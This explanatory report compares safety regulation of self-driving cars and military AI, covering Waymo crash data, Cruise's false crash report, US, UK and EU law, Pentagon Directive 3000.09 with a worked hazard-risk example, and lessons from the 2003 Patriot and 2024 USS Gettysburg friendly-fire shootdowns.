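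The evidence on deaths is still limited. Even zero deaths in 271.3 million miles would only show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1.10 per 100 million miles, which is about the same as the human rate. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven few miles on them. The cities where it operates also get very little snow. Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless mileage, so no comparable rates exist for them.

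Waymo compares its cars with a benchmark that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is the right comparison for measuring the effect on road deaths today, but a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. Nobody knows how much harder, because no records show how many miles such drivers travel.

### What Cruise left out

All of these studies depend on companies reporting their crashes honestly. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Local News Matters (2024), the Cruise car ran over her and stopped, but did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

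Pulling over is a common fallback for a self-driving car after a collision. Here it caused further harm because the car had the wrong information about where the woman was. Other fallbacks have the same weakness if they depend on sensors that have already missed the danger.

Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA, but its report left out the second movement and the dragging, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. A regulator reading it would have learned about a collision that another driver caused, but not about the car behavior that Cruise's engineers needed to fix.

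The state revoked Cruise's permit, and the company temporarily stopped all its operations. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement that let it avoid prosecution. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* adds that Cruise had to cooperate with investigators and send prosecutors annual reports. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year’s pedestrian crash*. The fines were small for a General Motors subsidiary, so losing the permit was probably the stronger penalty.

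### How the law differs by country

Britain and the European Union have moved closer to aviation's model than the United States has.

| | United States | Great Britain | EU and UN rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Makers certify their own vehicles; some states require permits | The government authorises each type of self-driving vehicle | A national authority approves each type after audits and tests |
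| Standard for the driving | No federal standard | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | No unreasonable risk to the public |
| After a crash | Companies report to NHTSA; the NTSB investigates a few | Statutory inspectors can investigate | Makers report to the approval authority |
| Stage reached | Reporting order in force; rules on driving in preparation | Act passed in 2024; full system planned for late 2027 | In force, with limits on what makers may sell |

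#### United States

NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021 under a Standing General Order. The order originally covered even trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. A 2025 amendment moved the damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers.

In July 2026, the federal government was developing requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from early 2026, would require companies to prepare safety cases. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a narrower bill that would set national standards to keep self-driving cars out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

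States have acted sooner. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) covers a new Texas law. It also describes a Waymo car that tried to enter a Houston carpool lane the wrong way in March and another that drove into floodwater in April. Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles over the flooding problem. A recall works much like an airworthiness directive, but a software fix can reach every car without a visit to a mechanic.

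#### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how its authorised vehicles drive. It is a crime for the company to withhold safety information from the government or to provide false safety information, and senior managers can be liable too. Cruise's omission is a good example of the conduct this offence is meant to prevent.

The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future harm, not to assign blame. They can enter premises and demand information. This closely follows aviation practice, except that the inspectors work for the same minister who authorises the vehicles, so they are less independent than the NTSB.

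The requirement to match "careful and competent" drivers is stricter than a requirement to match the average driver, but it has the measurement problem described above. Regulators will have to judge compliance mostly from how a car behaves in particular situations, such as whether it slows down near a school.

#### European Union and United Nations

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, lets authorities approve systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. Countries that apply it accept one another's approvals. Regulation 156 requires makers to have an audited process for software updates and to go back to the authority when an update affects something the authority approved. Aviation treats design changes similarly.

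The EU adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles in 2022. Under these rules, authorities audit the maker's safety management and run their own tests, and the maker has to report problems in service. The rules as adopted covered only up to 1,500 cars of each type a year. The UN's vehicle forum was due to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving, based on safety cases, audits and monitoring in service.

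### Which aviation practices have worked

Compulsory reporting has been the most useful measure. Without it, IIHS could not have checked Waymo's claims or counted other companies' crashes. The main gap in the reports is mileage, since ten crashes in a million miles is a rate 100 times higher than ten crashes in 100 million. Requiring companies to report driverless miles would add little work, because their cars already record the distance.

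Shared terms have worked less well. Waymo reports a driverless car as having no operator, while Cruise reported a remote operator. Jang found that a researcher who selected only crashes with no operator would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

Independent investigation worked in Tempe. The NTSB obtained the car's data and traced the death to decisions by Uber's managers as well as the operator's phone use. Uber re-enabled Volvo's emergency braking, put a second operator back in its test cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. But the NTSB has the staff to investigate only a small share of road crashes, and it could not make NHTSA or Arizona adopt its recommendations.

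Expanding in small steps has also worked for Waymo, which started in Phoenix in 2020 and reached San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin over the next four years. It now expands faster, and opened in Houston and Dallas in the same month of 2026. Relying on a human supervisor failed in Tempe, as the research on automation bias would predict.

Requiring approval before use has not been proven to make self-driving cars safer. The United States has the most driverless miles and requires no federal approval, yet its largest operator has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. This is an argument against making every company wait for a certificate. However, Uber and Cruise operated under the same federal system, which did little to keep out companies with poor safety practices. Although an approval process could not have shown a low death rate in advance, regulators could have used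 it to ask Uber what would stop the car if the operator looked away.

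## Approving AI for military use

The US military, unlike the federal regulators of Uber's test cars, asks safety questions before it fields an autonomous weapon. However, the officials who ask them work for the department that will use the weapon, and they can approve it despite a known danger.

Suppose the Army wants a target-recognition aid for an armed drone. A neural network draws a box on the camera image around each vehicle it classifies as an enemy tank. A remote operator then chooses a box and orders the drone to attack.

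### Deciding whether the drone is an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense sets the main rules in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by itself. A weapon's category determines whether it needs approval from the Pentagon's senior leaders.

| Category | Who selects the target | Senior review |
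|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks one target or a specific group | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, but an operator can stop it | Required, except to defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against objects such as missiles |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jamming |

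The Army's drone is semi-autonomous. The directive lets such a weapon identify, rank and point out targets, as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. If an update let the drone attack the highest-ranked target after losing its radio link, the drone would have an autonomous mode and need senior review, even though the network would make as many mistakes as before.

A semi-autonomous weapon still needs testing and legal review. But the directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, or systems that are not weapons, so a program that recommends targets to a headquarters may fall outside it completely.

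### The dispute over the definitions

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. No revised version appears to have become public by early December.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July, argued for keeping the Pentagon's categories but making them more precise. One problem is that the same machine can belong to two categories. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. The drones count as semi-autonomous partly because of how people choose to use them.

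The phrase "specific target group" is also unclear. The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks. At 30 kilometres per hour, each tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 314 square kilometres that may contain other vehicles.

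*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research organisation CSIS, proposes a larger change. It argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, while the important decisions are moving into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs hundreds of drones. Under its proposal, that software would count as an autonomous weapon if it could select and engage targets without an operator.

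The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), by contrast, classifies today's target-recommendation programs as decision aids, because people decide whether to act on the recommendations. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who wrote it, both worked on the subject at the Pentagon, where Horowitz was responsible for updating the directive. They also think autonomy is a matter of degree, so it is more useful to ask how autonomous a weapon is than whether it is autonomous.

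These positions are closer than they look, because both depend on whether a person really makes the decision. If software proposes 200 targets and an officer approves them all in ten minutes, the officer spends three seconds on each. That is too little time to check anything, so in practice the software has selected the targets. CSIS seems right that such a system needs scrutiny comparable to a weapon's. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define them. In 2016, US diplomats defended this vagueness by saying that the right level depends on the situation.

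Disagreement about the terms extends to weapons already in use. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, according to Just Security. CSIS writes in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Horowitz and Kahn note that after a decade, a UN group of government experts has agreed on how to characterise lethal autonomous weapons but not on how to define them. The group adopted its report on September 4, 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

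### Grading the hazards

Whatever the drone's category, its engineers must analyse its hazards under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard. They list the hazards, grade each one's risk, reduce it where they can, and check that the reduction worked. The standard ranks removing a hazard from the design above adding a safety device, and both above relying on warnings or training.

Engineers grade each risk by looking up its severity and probability in a matrix. The numbers in the first column are examples from the standard.

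| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

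"Catastrophic" here includes a single death or a $10 million loss, a lower threshold than in civil aviation. The probabilities are much less strict, however, because they cover an item's whole life instead of one flight hour.

One hazard of the Army's aid is a box around a friendly vehicle. The possible mishap is a strike that kills the crew, so the severity is catastrophic. Suppose operators use each aid for 200 attack decisions during its life, the network marks a friendly vehicle as an enemy in 1 of every 500, and operators fail to notice 5% of these errors. The expected number of mistaken strikes per aid is

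$$200\times\frac{1}{500}\times0.05=0.02$$

or about 1 in 50. That is "probable", so the risk is high.

The engineers then add a separate program that compares each target with a map of friendly positions and blocks the attack if they match. If it misses 1 error in 100, independently of the operator, the probability falls to 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. That is "remote", and the risk is now serious. (Civilian vehicles do not appear on the map, so the engineers would have to assess the danger to them separately.)

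This grade depends heavily on the operator, as Boeing's grade for MCAS depended on pilots. Skitka's students missed about 40% of unannounced events. If operators missed 40% of the network's errors instead of 5%, the probability would be 1 in 625, and the risk would be high again.

The standard handles software separately, since engineers can rarely calculate how often software will go wrong. The required checking depends on the worst possible mishap and on how much control the software has. In civil aviation, by contrast, a component that could cause a catastrophe gets strict treatment even if it only displays information. Under the military standard, an aid that only informs an operator would probably need an analysis of its requirements and architecture, plus safety tests. If the drone could attack by itself, engineers would also have to analyse the detailed design and the code, although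 they can learn little about a neural network by reading its code.

### Testing and review

The directive requires realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts. It defines "failure" more broadly than the FAA does, to include jamming, decoys, software errors and unexpected situations on the battlefield. A network that mistakes a ploughed strip for a runway would have failed by this definition, but not by the FAA's. The directive also specifies that minimising failures does not mean never attacking, so testers have to show that the weapon still does its job with an acceptable probability of unintended attacks.

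It doesn't set a maximum failure rate. Officials need "sufficient confidence", and the evidence required for that depends on the harm an unintended attack could cause. After a change to the software, testers have to check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. They may have to repeat the operational test of the whole system.

A drone with an autonomous mode needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the area and time its commander intended, and that the design accounts for risks to people who are not targets. A substantial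 change to the algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures requires new approval.

Lawyers also review the weapon before each decision. If the military need is urgent, any official who takes part in these reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review.

Outsiders can rarely tell how well the review of lethal autonomous weapons works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to name weapons that had gone through it. An aircraft's type certificate, by contrast, is public, so people at least know that the aircraft has one.

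### Accepting the remaining risk

After these steps, the aid still has a serious risk, which would probably prevent its approval in civil aviation. If each aid flies for 400 hours in its life, a probability of 1 in 5,000 works out at $5\times10^{-7}$ per flight hour, 500 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner. The FAA can grant exemptions, but an applicant normally has to petition for one and explain why it would be in the public interest.

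The Pentagon's rules allow a named official to accept the risk. A programme's manager can accept medium and low risks, the official in charge of a group of programmes can accept serious ones, and the service's head of acquisition can accept high ones. A representative of the soldiers who will use the system must agree to any serious or high risk. With these signatures and the other approvals, the Army can field the aid.

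The official who signs for a fleet of 5,000 aids accepts, on average, one fatal strike on a friendly crew over the life of the fleet. An advantage of this procedure is that somebody has to sign for that risk, but that person is usually also responsible for delivering the weapon on time.

### Why the civil model fits badly

#### The approver is also the user

Unlike an airline, which cannot certify its own airliners, an army approves its own weapons. It faces pressures similar to those on Boeing's delegated engineers, but in the army's case the final decision also stays inside the organisation.

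Military aviation shows that armed forces can separate the two roles. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence, graded the relevant fire hazard as improbable.

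Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review of 2009, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had left many hazards open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, during which managers paid more attention to budgets than to airworthiness.

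Britain's Military Aviation Authority, created in 2010, writes the rules for military aircraft and audits the people who fly and maintain them. It is part of the Ministry of Defence but separate from the commanders who operate the aircraft. The American services also have airworthiness authorities. These bodies are good evidence that independent approval is possible even when work is secret or urgent. However, they mainly judge whether an aircraft is safe to fly, and a drone that flies safely may still have a neural network that misidentifies targets.

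#### Not using a weapon is also dangerous

Passengers can fly on an older airliner while the FAA delays a new one, but soldiers may die if an army delays a weapon they need. Suppose the one mistaken strike expected from the 5,000 aids kills a crew of four. If the aids would save more than four soldiers by finding enemy tanks sooner, refusing approval would increase deaths on the Army's own side.

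Civil regulators make this kind of comparison for medicines, approving drugs that occasionally kill patients when trials show a large enough benefit. A military approver could demand the same kind of evidence by testing crews with and without the aid. Otherwise, the estimate of lives saved will usually come from people who want to field the weapon. The comparison also leaves out civilians near the battlefield, who share the danger but may get none of the benefit. They have no equivalent of the user representative who must agree to a serious risk.

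#### An enemy changes the operating conditions

The landing aid's maker can list the light conditions, weather and runway surfaces the network will face, and none of them will change in order to fool it. A military system also faces an enemy who will look for conditions that fool its network.

The Army's drone receives the friendly positions on its map by radio. If the enemy jams that radio, the map check stops working and the probability of a mistaken strike rises from 1 in 5,000 back to 1 in 50. The enemy would probably do this during an attack, when operators are busiest. A calculation based on how often radios break down by themselves would leave out this risk.

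Designers can prevent the drone from attacking when its map is out of date. The directive similarly requires a weapon to stop or request operator input if it cannot keep an attack within its limits. But this safeguard also lets the enemy disable the drone with a jammer, and the Army may then want to remove it. Testers can include jamming and decoys, but the results will be useful only until the enemy tries something else. Approval should therefore come with monitoring and an expiry date.

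#### Updates arrive faster than tests

Suppose testers want 95% confidence that the network marks fewer than 1 in 500 friendly vehicles as enemies. The network must classify about 1,500 different views of friendly vehicles without an error. At 50 a day in field trials, that takes 30 days. If the enemy's changes force an update every two weeks, the Army will never finish testing a version before the next one replaces it.

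The directive adds to this pressure by requiring tests to show that engineers can reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly. The requirement is sensible because a quick fix can also prevent further mistaken strikes. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8.

One solution is to update only the part that needs it. The Army could test the map check thoroughly and leave it unchanged while engineers retrain the network, as aviation does with runtime monitors. Engineers could also test every new version on stored images before a smaller field trial. This would catch old mistakes that have returned, but not new ones that the stored images don't trigger.

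#### A commercial model has no military function

General-purpose language models are as hard to grade for military use as for civilian use, and the military may not know what data the maker trained them on. Horowitz and Kahn add that using a language model in a weapon would greatly increase the testing the weapon needs, and that it is not yet clear how the model would make the weapon work better.

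However, the models are already in use at an earlier stage. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, systems such as Claude and ChatGPT can analyse large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets in conflicts such as the war in Iran. A model that counts only as a decision aid doesn't need the senior review in Directive 3000.09.

A contract can limit what a customer does with a model, but it is a poor substitute for approval. In early 2026, the Pentagon ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes as unprecedented coercive actions. NSPM-11 then required contracts to stop suppliers from disabling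 or degrading important systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* adds that these terms cover material changes to a model.

Control over changes should help testers, because the model they assess will not change without warning. But this control doesn't show that the model is good at finding tanks. As with the hospital's prescription checker, the practical answer is to approve one use at a time and test each on realistic cases.

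### Rules outside the Pentagon

Britain's main policy on military AI is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It applies to all of the ministry's AI, not only weapons, so it covers decision aids that the American directive might not cover. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer who is accountable for using AI responsibly. Teams assess ethical, legal and safety risks throughout a system's life. The riskiest projects need more senior approval, but the ministry still approves its own systems.

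Requirements for the human role remain loosely worded. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 countries called for "meaningful human control". An engineer could not use any of these phrases to determine whether three seconds per target is enough time for human review.

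Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined the protocol to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether international law would forbid it in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets rather than civilians.

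When a network recognises the targets, that last question depends on test results. An aid that works well in open desert may be unlawful to use in a crowded city, so lawyers need error rates for each setting. They also have to decide when a retrained system counts as a new weapon. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) discusses how to improve these reviews now that battlefield technology changes so quickly. Article 36 doesn't require a country to publish its reviews or let another country check them.

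The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or operates them. If a police force starts using a military drone's recognition software, the exclusion does not cover that use. The exclusion exists partly because member states are responsible for their own defence, but it means that the EU's most detailed AI requirements do not apply to some of the most dangerous systems.

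The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in 2023. The commission's nonbinding September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, recommends building legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start and applying them throughout its life. This matches good safety engineering, because when a late review finds a problem, there is rarely time to redesign the weapon.

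### Speed and oversight in the United States

The Pentagon's most independent tester is its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to the defense secretary and to Congress rather than to the managers of weapons programmes. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the director's office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The department said this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

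The Pentagon is seeking a large increase in spending on autonomous weapons. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group in 2027, roughly 240 times as much.

In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had also reorganised the programmes, creating a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned systems and for defences against them. Putting related programmes under one manager could make it clearer who is responsible for a decision. But if that manager is also responsible for accepting serious risks, the same person will have to field drones quickly and decide whether they are safe enough.

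In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots throughout the armed forces. He said Ukraine's lesson is the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would combine buying and operations and let soldiers work directly with engineers. A November 30 memo set a deadline of January 7, 2027, for choosing its commander and a target of October 1 for a first working version (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary law in time.

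There is a serious case for approving military AI quickly. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and a single small attack drone can need three to six people to operate it. Most drones become useless if an enemy cuts the radio link, so an army whose drones can finish a mission without one has a large advantage. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every engagement, and that the United States can't keep up by deliberating. It recommends experimenting now in training exercises, which would also produce safety evidence.

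A long approval process can itself endanger soldiers. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes an attempt to shorten it for weapons that shoot down drones. A base under attack might be in more danger waiting another year for such a weapon than using one with known faults.

Critics worry that the Pentagon will drop safeguards to save time. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if a new directive shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. In DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warns that weaker reviews could cause friendly fire and harm civilians. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for safeguards in the annual defence bill. Khlaaf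 and Myers West had already argued that fear of losing a race was lowering military safety standards.

The Pentagon's 2023 Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, subject to senior review, and exempts some defensive weapons from that review. It does not require a human in the loop for critical operational decisions, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS that there always is one and that the directive maintains this practice. Horowitz is less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. Commanders have a strong reason to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops, but this gives civilians less protection.

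The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would put much of the directive's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the weapons, which would keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Horowitz and Kahn criticise the draft's dozens of pages of detailed rules, and technical rules written into law could indeed go out of date quickly. The operational test office would have to check that the weapons work as expected against an enemy that adapts, so Congress would have to give it enough money and staff.

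## Learning from military accidents

The Senate's draft would make the Pentagon collect reports of failures and near misses, but these are useful only if the armed forces act on them. One of the best-documented tests of whether they do is the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Although the Patriot identified targets with written rules rather than a neural network, its crews, like the operator of the Army's target-recognition aid, had to decide quickly whether to trust a computer's identification.

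A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control truck. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where far fewer objects can be mistaken for a target. Hawley is an Army psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s.

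The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step of an interception. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper urging caution, but the Army did not act on it. After the 2003 shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

### The British Tornado

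Late on March 22, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which is supposed to reply with a code, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

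The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the eight contributing factors found by the British board of inquiry. Programmers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the criteria were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.

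The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit showed no warning of it. The battery could also have queried the aircraft with a second type of code, but nobody had loaded that code. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew knew little about friendly aircraft nearby.

Training made these faults more dangerous. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they had little practice at recognising false alarms. The board concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

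The crew's check was also weaker than it looked. A single fault on the Tornado misled both the computer, which treated the missing IFF reply as one sign of a missile, and the crew, who then relied on the same missing reply.

### The Navy F/A-18

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before the system fired. Eleven days later, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq when a Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile. The battalion's command centre accepted the report. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that these matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident".

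The missile track was false, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. By his account, the officer in charge told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so bringing the launchers to ready caused them to fire. The Patriot's newest missile uses its own seeker as it nears its target. With no ballistic missile to find, it locked on to one of the F/A-18s and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

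Central Command's public summary instead stated that the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles. The difference matters because a misunderstood automatic mode and a mistaken decision to fire need different remedies.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) adds details from a reporter who had travelled with the battalion, some from unnamed sources. The crew could have called up the target's speed, which would have helped distinguish a jet from a missile, but the Patriots launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen showed the second F/A-18 as a missile. The officers there had more time, so they examined the flight data and held fire despite orders to launch.

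### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the same 30 days.

The Patriot's two wrongful shootdowns occurred over 41,000 flights, an error rate of one in 20,500 flights. They also made up 18% of its 11 engagements. When almost all aircraft are friendly, even very rare errors can account for a large share of engagements.

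The board found that the main IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence units also shared too little information. The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, so the board recommended giving operators more control.

Giving operators more control will help only if they can use it. After the shootdowns, an Army general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at this kind of supervision. Narrower classification criteria, reliable IFF and safe corridors for returning aircraft are probably better remedies, because they still work when an operator is slow or distracted.

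### What changed after 2003

The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its identification friend or foe (IFF) system with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

The US Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and still held that authority in 2017. This made another mistaken launch less likely, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles arrived during the invasion, so the rule's downside never became clear.

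The Army also added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not make the courses much longer, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley reports that in tests of new software, crews still made the same kinds of errors when events did not follow the script. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, though it would still count as supervised under Directive 3000.09.

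A more recent shootdown helps show whether the lessons reached another service. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two Navy Super Hornets over the Red Sea. One crew ejected just before a missile destroyed their jet, and another missile missed the second jet by one or two aircraft lengths. The Navy published its investigation a year later. The table's information on the Gettysburg comes from Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

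| | Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | USS Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken for | An anti-radiation missile | An anti-ship cruise missile |
| IFF | Fault on the aircraft; one type of code missing at the battery | Repeated faults that the carrier's strike group had barely addressed |
| Links with other units | Communications equipment still in transit | Data network unreliable for weeks, and down for about three hours that evening |
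| Training | Emphasised speed and trust in the system | Too little with the rest of the strike group |

Investigators found the Gettysburg captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the ship, similar to the problem airlines address with crew resource management. Automation was not the main problem, but the Defense Science Board's warnings about IFF and shared information still applied almost unchanged twenty years later. Investigators can correctly identify a weakness even when no one has the money or authority to fix it across all the services.

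### Safety inquiries and legal inquiries

The US armed forces often investigate a serious accident twice. In a safety inquiry, investigators look for ways to prevent another accident. They can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use those statements to punish anyone. In a separate legal inquiry, investigators gather evidence for discipline, lawsuits and the public. They normally receive the physical evidence and recorded data, but not the confidential statements.

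This protection, called safety privilege, also applies when suppliers request the statements. In 1973 an Air Force pilot was badly injured while ejecting from an F-106 and later sued the companies behind the ejection equipment. The companies asked the Air Force for the confidential statements that he and the airman who maintained his parachute had given to safety investigators. In United States v. Weber Aircraft (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold them.

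Classification, a separate restriction, protects information that could help an enemy, and it can cover technical findings as well as testimony. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified, and only a short summary is public.

The Patriot battalion shows why privilege could be useful. An officer who expects punishment has reason not to admit forgetting that the batteries were in automatic mode, but designers and instructors need to know that. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, while Central Command told The Washington Post that it would discipline nobody. Both could be true if a senior commander rejected the recommendation. The argument for privilege is plausible, but it rests mostly on investigators' experience. There seems to be no good comparison of similar inquiries with and without privilege.

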